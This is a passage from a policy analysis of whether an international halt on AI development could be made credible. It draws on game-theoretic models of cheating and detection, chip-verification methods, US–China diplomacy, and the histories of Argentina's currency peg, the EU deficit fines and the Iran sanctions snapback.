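| 1 to 6 | 10% | 0% |
| 7 | 10% | 22% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 57% |
| 9 | 25% | 67% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% |

Before the last year, nobody can predict exactly when an unbound policymaker will break the promise. If people were sure it would happen in year 8, then zero inflation that year would convince them that the policymaker was bound, and the policymaker would gain much more by waiting to surprise them in year 9.

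The public learns nothing from good behaviour in the first six years, because bound and unbound policymakers both behave well then. Its confidence rises only after years in which an unbound policymaker might have given in to temptation. Similarly, a year of compliance with a halt should reassure a rival very little if neither state had much to gain by cheating. Compliance is better evidence when one of them could have gained a large lead.

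The public's doubts also hurt a policymaker who is bound to the rule. From year 8, people expect half the inflation that discretion would produce, so zero inflation is lower than they expected and output falls below normal. Backus and Driffill likewise found that attempts to reduce inflation may cause a recession. A state that sincerely intended to maintain its halt could be hurt in a similar way if its rival doubted it and kept stockpiling chips.

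The public in Barro's model knows what inflation was, but a rival state may not know whether a halt was kept. Suppose a rival thinks a state is equally likely to be keeping a halt or secretly breaking it, and that inspectors have a one-in-three chance of catching a secret programme within a year. If they find nothing that year, the rival's confidence that the state is keeping the halt rises only from 50 to 60 percent.

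### Tying hands and paying up front

A state can try to show its intentions at once instead of waiting for years of compliance to build trust. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways to do this. Leaders *tie their hands* by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they break their word, for example by making a public promise that voters will hold them to. They *sink costs* by taking on an expense immediately, such as that of mobilizing troops, whatever they do later.

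The difference matters in the earlier game between two states. Suppose A's leaders are sincere and, as before, value racing alone at only 2. Gaining B's trust raises their payoff from 1, for a joint race, to 3, for a joint halt, so they would sacrifice up to 2 for it. Insincere leaders would exploit B's trust by racing alone, which is worth 4 to them. They would sacrifice up to 3 for that trust, and so would match any sacrifice sincere leaders were willing to make.

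A penalty of 1.5 for breaking the halt works better. It reduces insincere leaders' payoff from racing alone to 2.5, less than the 3 they get by keeping the halt. Sincere leaders never incur the penalty.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach the same conclusion about the related question of how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state has more to gain from appearing restrained than a restrained state does, so it will always be willing to match a restrained state's sunk costs.

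For a halt, the main acts could be classified as follows:

| Act | Kind of signal | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders promise publicly to halt, or a legislature ratifies a treaty | Ties hands | Damages their reputation if they break it |
| A state pays a deposit that it loses if it cheats | Ties hands | Adds a material loss |
| A state pays companies to cancel chip orders | Sinks costs | Shows willingness to pay, but companies can order again |
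| A state finances inspectors every year | Sinks costs in instalments | Has little effect on the temptation to cheat, apart from what the inspectors find |
| A state dismantles data centres or puts chips in joint custody | Both | Wastes money now and makes restarting slower |

A treaty organisation can also create commitments or send costly signals. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes these as two major ways such bodies might influence states.

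Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone would restrain a state that expected AI to give it overwhelming power. Its voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, and other countries might no longer be able to retaliate. A deposit avoids some of these problems, but if AI made the country much richer, a sum that looked large at signing might later seem trivial. Drafters could ask for part of the deposit in chips held abroad. The chips would probably keep their value better because a state that broke the halt would want them.

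When today's leaders signal what they want, a rival learns little about how they would behave once they had the power to dominate others, and the signal cannot bind their successors. Dismantling a data centre is useful because it restricts later leaders, whatever their intentions.

### How long a rival has to respond

A penalty deters cheating only if somebody discovers it in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time a state would have and why that time might shrink during a halt.

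In the main example, one state leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's knowledge. If the leader stops, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. The follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. If that research proceeds at a constant speed, then

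catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/g

where g is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With g at about 0.13 and u at about 3.9, a follower that had been keeping pace six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as models improve. The follower again needs 12 months, and diffusion supplies 81 percent of its initial progress.

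If both states halt, the gap between their models stays the same, but both keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, so each state's capacity for research doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later begins from the same position with more computing power, so it reaches the leader's level sooner. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the halt to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. The *response window* is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

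The states enter the agreement voluntarily. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and if the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each pays for the monitoring and then decides whether to stay halted or advance in secret. When one state cheats, monitoring produces an average of m findings a month. If a finding arrives within the window, the other state restarts and both end up in an open race. Otherwise the cheater succeeds. Gan gives each state these payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

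| Outcome for a state | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both stay halted (C) | 2.5 |
| It cheats and the rival does not respond (T) | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 1.0 |
| It stays halted while the rival advances (S) | 0.6 |

The order is the same as in the earlier two-state game. If the window lasts W months, a cheater escapes discovery with probability e^(−mW). Staying halted is at least as good as cheating if

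m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/W

With these payoffs the logarithm is 0.383, so a 12-month window requires about 0.032 findings a month. A cheater would have only a 32 percent chance of being caught in time, but that is enough to deter it because cheating gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

Each state also gains only 1.5 by avoiding a race, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. Monitoring costs each state 27 × m, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Cooperation is therefore possible if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either state gains from cooperating. In the example, this requires a window of at least 6.89 months.

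| Month of the halt | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but paying for it would leave both states worse off than a race, which is worth 1.

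That date rests on several assumptions besides the growth of computing power and the follower's six-month lag:

- Each state values survival at 1 and control of the strategic outcome at 4, and expects to win half of that control in a race.
- The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both halt, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.
- Developing AI costs a state 0.8, and staying halted costs 0.2.
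- The halt should last 36 months, and a state that discovers cheating can restart immediately.
- If the leader cheats, the follower always has 12 months to respond.
- Findings are public and always true, and a state that starts cheating cannot stop.
- A state loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the date considerably:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
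|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's own cheating also gets faster as computing power grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |
| Both states carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

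Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, and the assumption about being overtaken is especially open to question. In the same model, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the halted leader, but if the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts. The follower's breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead has value in itself, perhaps for military use.

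Deterring cheating is also different from making it unlikely to succeed. A state that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. If each state insisted on at least an even chance of catching the other, the start of the halt would require ln(2)/12, or 0.058, findings a month. This would reduce each state's payoff by 1.56, already more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

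The window shrinks because the states keep adding chips while their models stay the same. This explanation is more convincing than any particular date. A ceiling on training runs alone would allow this buildup, so a halt meant to last for years should also limit the number of chips.

### What inspectors could discover

Whether a rival gets enough warning depends on what inspectors can detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the possible methods and finds that most would need years of research and development, but that physical access could often make up for missing technology.

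| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras in data centres | Whether declared chips have disappeared | Usable immediately if states allow access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Secret projects | Well established in other fields |
| Limits on how much data can pass between groups of chips | Whether chips could efficiently join a large training run | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology |
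| Chips that report their own location | Whether someone has moved them | Probably needs better protection against tampering |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips | What the chips have been doing | One version might take less than two years to design and test |
| Repeating part of a developer's declared work | Whether its records are accurate | Needs a data centre that both states trust |

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres. Only a few suppliers make the chips, whereas a state might spread a large training run over many small sites. Tracking could also give earlier warning, since inspectors might notice missing chips before anyone used them.

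Research into better training methods is much harder to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in two leading models took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Researchers do need larger experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, and those are easier to detect.

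Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on research, including inspectors stationed inside companies, automated code reviews and rewards for whistleblowers. Some of these methods are not ready for use. The most relevant human researchers probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so governments could concentrate on them. But AI systems are doing more of this research, and a state can copy them and hide them much more easily than it can hide people.

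The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives some reason for caution about surprise inspections. It lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power.

These methods could probably give useful warning of a very large secret training run if inspectors knew where most of the chips were. They would be less likely to reveal the research that came before it. A state could spend a year improving its AI methods on a few chips and then need only a short training run to overtake its rival. The time left to respond after detection might therefore be much shorter than Gan's figures.

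### Making the response believable

Monitoring deters cheating only if the state that detects a breach would rather respond than ignore it. In Gan's example, the leader's threat to restart is believable because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting while the follower advances is worth only 0.6. Gan also considers a more dangerous case, in which racing from the start of the halt has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breach.

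In this scenario, safety research during the halt gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4, but the two states would somehow have to get through the first six months without an effective threat.

The more dangerous a government thinks AI is, the more easily its rival can believe that it will stay halted. But the same fear makes its threat to resume development if the rival cheats less credible. This can weaken the halt, so such a government needs some other way to punish a breach.

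Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "trade throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In the two-state game, a rival that expects A to stay halted gets 4 by racing and 3 by halting, so trade restrictions that reduced its payoff from racing by more than 1 would make halting the better choice.

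The threat of restrictions would also have to be believable, but restrictions hurt the country that imposes them too. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* points out that China has retaliated against American export controls by requiring licences for exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which has given each country leverage over the other. It also reports the objection that broad restrictions may speed up China's efforts to become self-sufficient. If so, each round of restrictions might leave the United States with less to threaten next time.

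Pressure can also make negotiation harder. *Will Donald Trump's China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?* (Yang, 2026) cites analysts who warned before the September 2026 summit that new tariffs and technology restrictions risked souring the meeting. They were concerned with trade policy in general, but a threat aimed at China's AI industry could easily have the same effect.

Washington's aims add to the uncertainty. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group describes American technology controls as divided between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, and expects something in between. This would weaken the threat. Beijing has less reason to fear controls that Washington might relax in return for unrelated concessions, and it would gain no relief from them by agreeing to a halt if Washington would keep them in place whatever China did about AI.

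The threat of restrictions must therefore come with a promise to lift them once inspectors confirm that China has complied. An agreement could also make the penalty take effect unless members vote to stop it, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did for UN sanctions. Neither measure would resolve China's objection to remaining permanently in second place, because halting both countries at once preserves whatever lead the United States has when the halt begins.

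### Whether the United States and China could agree

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries don't need to trust each other. Neither benefits from AI that escapes human control or helps someone cause a biological catastrophe, even if they agree on little else. Wagman says they should decide in advance which warning signs would require them to slow or pause specific kinds of development. The aim is to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying is in each side's interest.

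Gan's condition for cooperation is much the same idea. It requires warning signs that both states can observe, but it doesn't require either state to like or trust the other. Some of the signs Wagman suggests, such as an unusual rise in chip use, might be visible from outside. Others, such as how much research AI systems do on their own, depend on evidence from inside the laboratories.

Shortly before the September summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted in *AI Safety* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would agree on very little about AI. The Atlantic Council was more cautious in the headline of *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), where it also advised readers not to count them out. The summit set no limits on development, so the sceptics were right about that meeting. A full pause was always the least likely result, since it is the most difficult of the agreements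 Amodei ranked.

A more lasting obstacle is that inspections reveal secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Inspectors who examined data centres could learn a lot about military AI. Gan's model counts only the resources used for monitoring, so it probably makes agreement look easier than it would be.

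In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that AI should always remain under human control and that all countries have an equal right to develop it. It also opposed exclusive groups and unilateral coercive measures that hold other countries back. China could accept shared safety limits under these principles, but it would have reason to reject a halt that preserved an American lead, or one that it had signed under the threat of trade restrictions.

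The two governments have reached one narrow agreement. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that a human, rather than AI, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats this as a modest starting point. But neither country had to stop developing anything or let inspectors in, so the agreement is weak evidence that they could agree on a halt.

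*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race to build AI far more capable than humans. It observes that China's public behaviour does not obviously suggest it is racing, but that China may feel compelled to start if it comes to believe the United States is. If this is correct, China's choice depends on what the United States does, and a credible American commitment could change it. However, public behaviour is poor evidence of secret plans, as Barro's imitating policymaker shows.

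### Rules set jointly and rules set alone

If the states did negotiate, their joint rule might be stricter or laxer than the rules each would choose alone. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion in a World Economy* (Halac and Yared, 2015) studies this question for limits on government deficits. Each government in the model is tempted to overspend but has private information about its needs, so a deficit limit involves the same trade-off as a cap on inflation.

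Governments that set their borrowing limits separately ignore the limits' combined effect on world interest rates. Each country's borrowing raises rates for all the others, which hurts most where the need to borrow is greatest. A joint limit takes this into account, so it is stricter than separate limits if the temptation to overspend is small.

If governments are strongly tempted to overspend, the joint limit is laxer, because strict limits everywhere would lower interest rates and tempt governments to borrow more. Halac and Yared see a similar effect in Europe before the financial crisis. Between 2003 and 2008, Germany reduced its deficit from 4.2 to 0.2 percent of GDP, which helped lower interest rates across the region, while Greece's deficit rose from 7.8 to 10.2 percent.

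A state that stopped buying AI chips might make them cheaper for its rival, so strict restraint by one country could encourage development in another. The same risk would arise if one party to a joint agreement adopted much tighter limits than the text required.

The comparison is limited because countries in Halac and Yared's model affect one another only through interest rates. In AI development, one state's work can endanger everyone directly and can also take away a rival's strategic lead. Both effects favour a stricter joint rule. A state that acts alone bears the whole strategic disadvantage of its restraint while sharing the safety benefit with others, whereas a joint halt reduces that disadvantage for each state.

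Negotiation may still weaken the agreement's terms. Each state has to prefer the agreement to a race, so the less worried state can limit how strict the terms are. They would probably be stricter than what either state would do alone, but laxer than the more worried state wanted.

### When detection can replace a binding rule

States that could detect and answer a breach quickly enough would not need to bind themselves to the halt. Suppose that the payoffs in the two-state game are yearly rates and that the halt has one year left. A cheater earns at a rate of 4 until its rival responds after t months, and at a rate of 1 after that. Over the year it gets

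[4t + (12 − t)]/12 = 1 + t/4

A state would get 3 by staying halted, so it would not gain by cheating if the other state responded within eight months. Each state can then keep full discretion to resume, and its readiness to do so deters the other from cheating. If only three months of the halt remained, the other state would have to respond within two months, so a halt with a fixed end date needs faster detection as that date approaches.

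The response must also come before the cheater gains a decisive lead. In Gan's example, the window for responding falls to 5.7 months after two years, so an eight-month response would be too slow. A state could restart faster by keeping its data centres ready for use, but this would also help it to cheat. If both states do this, each may therefore have less time to respond to the other.

Fast detection cannot replace a binding rule unless the threatened response is believable. A government that considers racing too dangerous to use as a punishment needs to arrange another one beforehand, and may have to bind itself to carry it out. Detection also can't do much about research that needs only a few chips. A domestic ban could help with that by changing what researchers and investors are willing to do. Scher's informal, speculative estimate is that making such research illegal would reduce the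 total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. But a ban would not stop a government from running a secret project unless somebody inside was willing to report it.

Detection also depends on a promise, because inspectors can work only while the host country lets them in. Even two states that keep their freedom to resume development therefore need a binding rule on access that treats refusing or expelling inspectors as a breach. A rival will know about an expulsion the same day, even though it may not detect a hidden training run.

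## How automatic rules written by governments have held up

A government can try to make a promise or threat believable by writing it into law so that it takes effect without a new political decision. Argentina did this for its currency in 1991, the European Union for penalties on budget deficits in 2011, and the UN Security Council for sanctions on Iran in 2015. All three rules ran into serious trouble, each at a different point. Drafters can learn from these cases how automatic rules break down, but they can't infer from three hand-picked examples how often such rules succeed.

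### Argentina's currency peg

By early 1991 Argentina had gone through more than a decade of high inflation, including hyperinflation, and several failed attempts to stop it. In February prices rose by 27 percent, a rate that would multiply them almost eighteenfold in a year. The government was tempted to pay its bills by creating money, and people had good reason to expect it to do so again.

Congress responded with *Ley 23.928, conocida como ley de Convertibilidad* (Congreso Nacional, 1991). The law fixed the price of a dollar at 10,000 australes from April 1 and required the central bank to sell dollars at that price on demand. The bank's reserves had to be worth at least as much as the money it had issued. The law also banned contracts that raised payments automatically with inflation. A new peso, worth one dollar, replaced the austral in 1992. The law had no end date and set no conditions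 under which the government could suspend or change the rate.

Argentina's rule brought inflation down very quickly. Monthly inflation had fallen to 2.8 percent by May 1991, according to *Report on the Evaluation of the Role of the IMF in Argentina* (Takagi, Cohen and colleagues, 2004). Prices rose by 17.5 percent during 1992, 7.4 percent during 1993 and 0.1 percent during 1996. The economy grew by an average of nearly 6 percent a year between 1991 and 1998.

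The peg also survived its first costly test. When a financial crisis in Mexico frightened investors in 1995, Argentina's output fell by 2.8 percent, but the government kept the exchange rate and growth returned the next year. Argentina had also been lucky, because the dollar was fairly weak, Brazil was buying more of its exports, and foreign capital soon came back. Many observers still took the peg's survival as proof that it was robust, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had been sceptical, became much more confident.

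External conditions worsened for Argentina in 1998. Russia defaulted that August, and investors withdrew from developing countries. Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued its currency early in 1999, and the dollar rose against the euro. The real exchange rate in this table compares Argentine prices with those of Argentina's trading partners, so a higher number means Argentine goods were more expensive.

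| Year | Growth (%) | Inflation (%) | Public debt (% of GDP) | Real exchange rate (1990 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 40.9 | 171 |
| 1999 | −3.4 | −1.8 | 47.6 | 178 |
| 2000 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 50.9 | 185 |
| 2001 | −4.4 | −1.5 | 62.2 | 185 |
| 2002 | −10.9 | 41.0 | – | 72 |

A country in this position would normally let its currency fall. Argentina had tied the peso to the dollar, so its goods could become cheaper only if its own prices and wages fell, which happened too slowly. Prices dropped by about 4 percent over three years of recession, but Argentine goods still became 8 percent more expensive relative to those of its trading partners because the peso had risen with the dollar.

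The inflation model predicts this rigidity, but the lack of a planned exit made it worse. Much of the public debt was in foreign currency, and dollars were widely used in the economy. If the peso lost half its value, a dollar debt worth 50 percent of GDP would rise to about 100 percent. Leaving the peg became more expensive as more people relied on it.

Fear of a panic also kept officials from preparing. IMF staff began seriously considering an exit in 1999 but did not raise it with the government, partly because a leak might have caused the run on the peso they wanted to avoid. In January 2001 the IMF enlarged its lending without a fallback plan. The government refused to discuss one, and the IMF did not insist.

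Argentina's government tried to protect one automatic rule, the peso's peg to the dollar, with another. A "zero deficit" law in 2001 required across-the-board spending cuts whenever a deficit was expected, which investors generally thought impractical. Depositors took their money out of the banks, and in December the government restricted withdrawals. The IMF stopped lending, President Fernando de la Rúa resigned, and the country defaulted on part of its debt. In early January 2002 Argentina abandoned the peg. By the end of that year, a dollar cost 3.4 pesos, unemployment had passed 20 percent, and output had fallen by nearly 20 percent since 1998.

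Michael Mussa, a former chief economist of the IMF, argued that weak fiscal policy was a critical cause of the crisis. The government missed its deficit targets every year from 1994, and the IMF kept granting waivers. Debt also grew outside the budget, because courts ordered the state to pay old pension claims and other past obligations came due. If Argentina had run surpluses in the good years, it could have borrowed to get through the recession. Other economists blame the rigid exchange rate or the sudden loss of foreign capital.

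Takagi and colleagues say the weakness was the combination of loose budgets and a fixed exchange rate, which seems right. A government that cannot print money or devalue needs low debt, but the convertibility law did not require it. A ceiling on AI training runs without a limit on chips would have a similar gap.

The collapse is also a reason to set the terms of exit at the start, when nobody expects to use them and discussing them causes no alarm. Takagi and colleagues recommend that the IMF adopt "stop-loss rules", criteria set at the start of a crisis for deciding whether a strategy is working. An agreement to halt AI development could include similar criteria for reviewing its ceilings, so that asking for a review would not look like preparing to leave.

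### The European deficit rules

Members of the European Union must keep their budget deficits at or below 3 percent of GDP, with limited exceptions, and those that use the euro can be fined if they persistently fail to. Governments are tempted to exceed the limit because borrowing gains them votes while other members bear some of the consequences, such as higher interest rates or pressure to rescue them. Originally, a fine required the approval of finance ministers whose own countries might later be fined.

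France and Germany tested this arrangement in 2003, when both were over the limit. The European Commission, the Union's executive, recommended the next step towards sanctions, which needed two-thirds of the weighted votes of the other euro countries. A country could not vote on its own case, but France and Germany could vote on each other's. On November 25 the recommendations failed to get enough votes, and the ministers put the proceedings on hold.

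The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' decision to suspend the proceedings. But the court also held that their failure to reach a majority was not a decision it could annul. Ministers could therefore still prevent enforcement by not voting for it, and in 2005 the governments loosened the rule.

Compliance with the 3 percent limit was also harder to observe than it might seem. In October 2009 Greece told its partners that its deficit that year would be about 12.5 percent of GDP, after forecasting 3.7 percent in the spring. A debt crisis followed, and in 2011 the Union strengthened its penalties.

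The new law made ministers vote to block a sanction rather than to approve it. Its preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2011/1173*, states that the role of the Council of ministers in decisions on sanctions should be limited. According to the European Parliament summary, the Commission could recommend that a country lodge a deposit of 0.2 percent of its GDP, which would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected the recommendation within 10 days. The same procedure applied to fines. Under this rule, France and Germany would have had to assemble a large majority against the Commission to escape, rather than just deny it a majority.

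Spain and Portugal were the first real test. In July 2016 the Council found that neither had taken effective action to reduce its deficit. A fine of 0.2 percent of GDP would have been roughly €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. But the law allowed the Commission to recommend a smaller fine or none, and on July 27 it recommended zero, citing the difficult economic conditions and both countries' reforms. The ministers let this stand in August. The reversed vote was meant to stop lenient governments from blocking penalties, but in this case it made it harder for any strict governments to overturn the Commission's recommendation not to fine.

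Defenders of the decision can point out that Portugal's deficit fell below 3 percent of GDP in 2016 and Spain's in 2018, although an economic recovery helped both. The case still shows that the reform moved discretion to the Commission, which chose whether to propose a penalty that governments could no longer easily block.

One penalty under the 2011 law did hold. In 2015 the Council fined Spain €18.9 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its health spending. Parltrack, a database of European legislation, lists the Commission's report on the manipulation of statistics in Spain. The fine was less than a hundredth of the one Spain would escape the next year. The breach was in the past, investigators could document it, and the sum was too small to harm the economy. A single case cannot show which of these mattered most, but a halt might need small, routine penalties for faults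 such as late declarations, as well as a large one for a forbidden training run.

The Union has also used escape clauses heavily. It activated a general one in March 2020, when the pandemic caused an obvious and severe downturn, and kept it in force through 2023. Revised rules in 2024 added a national clause for exceptional circumstances outside a government's control. In March 2025 the Commission invited members to use this clause together for defence spending, and in July the Council approved it for 15 of them. Each may exceed its spending limits by up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028.

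The threat from Russia meets the condition that a government should not have caused the emergency it relies on. It is less obviously temporary, since Russia had launched its full invasion of Ukraine three years earlier and rearmament takes many years. The clause limits the size and duration of the extra spending. But under the pandemic and defence clauses, those 15 countries will have had some exemption in eight of the nine years from 2020 to 2028. Drafters of a halt could prevent this by limiting the total time a state may spend under exceptions, as well as the length of each one.

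### The return of sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The Security Council needs nine votes out of 15 to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. According to an interview in Just Security, the negotiators worried that if Iran broke the agreement, one of the five would block new sanctions. So they changed the question the Council would vote on.

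Paragraphs 11 and 12 of UN Security Council Resolution 2231 set out a procedure known as *snapback*. Any state in the agreement can notify the Council of another's "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions then return unless the Council adopts a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. A permanent member can therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, but it cannot protect Iran by using its veto or preventing a vote.

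The design made sanctions easy to restore but gave states no more reason to restore them. Iran had declared, in a statement the resolution recorded, that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the agreement. A state that restored them could therefore expect Iran to abandon whatever limits it still observed. Iran also had no remedy when the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, because the procedure could only reimpose sanctions on Iran.

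Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and eventually enriched uranium to 60 percent purity. The agreement allowed 3.67 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) recounts how France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the "E3") began the agreement's dispute procedure in January 2020 and then suspended it. In August 2020 the United States tried to restore the sanctions, but most of the Council held that it had given up this right by leaving the agreement.

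A deadline eventually forced the E3 to choose. The resolution, including the power to restore sanctions, would expire on October 18, 2025. Russia would also take over the Council's presidency that month. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, Iran suspended its cooperation with UN inspectors, and the E3 started the procedure with just enough time to finish it:

- **August 28:** The E3 notified the Council, citing a uranium stockpile more than 40 times the agreed limit. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its most enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.
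- **September 8:** South Korea, which held the presidency, presented the draft resolution to continue relief.
- **September 9:** Iran agreed with the inspectors on how to resume cooperation, but without dates that would bind it.
- **September 19:** The draft failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions.
- **September 26:** A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the existing arrangement by six months failed by the same margin.
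- **September 27–28:** The 30 days ended, and according to the E3 and their allies the old sanctions returned.

Russia, China and Iran deny that the last step happened. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) sets out their legal arguments. They say the E3 acted in bad faith by rejecting Iran's late concessions and skipped the dispute procedure that the agreement required before any notification. They also argue that the E3 could not enforce an agreement they had broken themselves by failing to protect trade with Iran. On this view, the resolution expired in October and the old sanctions ended with it.

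The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports the British representative's reply that the text required only a participant's notification. Paragraph 11 supports this reading, since it refers only to what the notifying state "believes". But the full agreement, which was annexed to the resolution, describes earlier steps. The E3 had also once made the same objection, telling Iran that it could not reduce its compliance before it had exhausted the dispute procedure. As for the E3's own breaches, Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has generally not accepted the argument that a party at fault loses its rights. The drafters could have avoided much of this dispute by stating whether the notification depended on the earlier steps.

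The greater weakness appeared after the sanctions returned. The committee that supervises them includes all 15 Council members and needs consensus for every decision, even to adopt an agenda. The return of sanctions also revived a panel of experts to report on violations, but *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the panel had no members for a year because appointing them also required consensus.

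On September 17, 2026, eleven members voted to renew the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal. The committee survived because it has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. Like the opponents of the early American central banks, the panel's opponents only had to block its renewal.

The sanctions remained in effect and individual governments could still apply them, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). France suggested studying other ways to ensure enforcement. One possibility was a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one that followed a Russian veto over North Korea. But by then UN inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium for more than a year, and Iran was at war. Nobody can separate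 the effect of the restored sanctions on Iran's behaviour from that of the bombing and the war.

### What happens when no majority forms

The European and Iranian rules differ from ordinary voting in what happens when too few states agree. To see how much this matters, suppose nine states vote on a penalty, each independently as likely to favour it as to oppose it.

| Voting rule | Chance that the penalty applies |
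|---|---|
| Six of the nine must vote for the penalty | 25% |
| The penalty applies unless six vote against it | 75% |
| The penalty applies unless six vote for relief, and any of five permanent members can veto relief | 97% |

The states' opinions are the same in every row. The top row resembles the European procedure in 2003, the middle row the procedure after 2011, and the bottom row Resolution 2231. But these chances apply only once somebody has started the process. The Commission declined to propose a fine in 2016, and the E3 did not submit their notification until six years after Iran's first breaches.

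| Rule | Who had to act | Who could block it | What others could observe | First costly use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina's peg | The central bank, by selling dollars on demand | Congress, by changing the law | The exchange rate, immediately | Survived in 1995, collapsed in 2001–02 |
| European fines, 2003 | The Commission, then two-thirds of the weighted votes | A little over a third of the votes | Deficits, late and sometimes misreported | Failed |
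| European fines after 2011 | The Council, by finding a failure to act, then the Commission | The Commission, or a qualified majority | The same | Fines set at zero in 2016 |
| Iran sanctions | One participant | Nobody, once the 30 days had begun, unless the Council voted for relief | The uranium stockpile, until inspectors lost access | Sanctions returned, but Russia and China blocked the bodies meant to enforce them |

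Argentina's rule was the easiest to observe and needed the least political action, and it caused the most damage when it failed. The reversed votes had a different weakness. The penalty looked certain in the text, but someone still had to be willing to ask for it.

### What carries over to a halt

Reversing the vote helps much less in an agreement between two states. If both must agree that one has cheated, the accused can always refuse. Under the reversed rule, the accusation stands unless both agree to reject it, so the accuser can decide alone, and a state that wants to resume development need only make an accusation. A two-state halt therefore needs a third party to establish the facts, as the panel does in the sample pause clause.

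The trouble over Iran's panel of experts exposes a gap in that clause, which gives its panel 21 days to decide but does not say what happens if one party refuses to appoint members or the panel reaches no decision. A state that wanted to restart could sabotage the panel if the lack of a decision allowed a suspension, and a state that was cheating could sabotage it if the lack of a decision prevented one. The parties should appoint the panel before the ceilings take effect and keep its members in office until replacements arrive. If one party obstructs the panel, the default outcome should go against that party. If the panel is honestly deadlocked, the text could allow a short suspension with the same limits on training runs, followed by a new panel.

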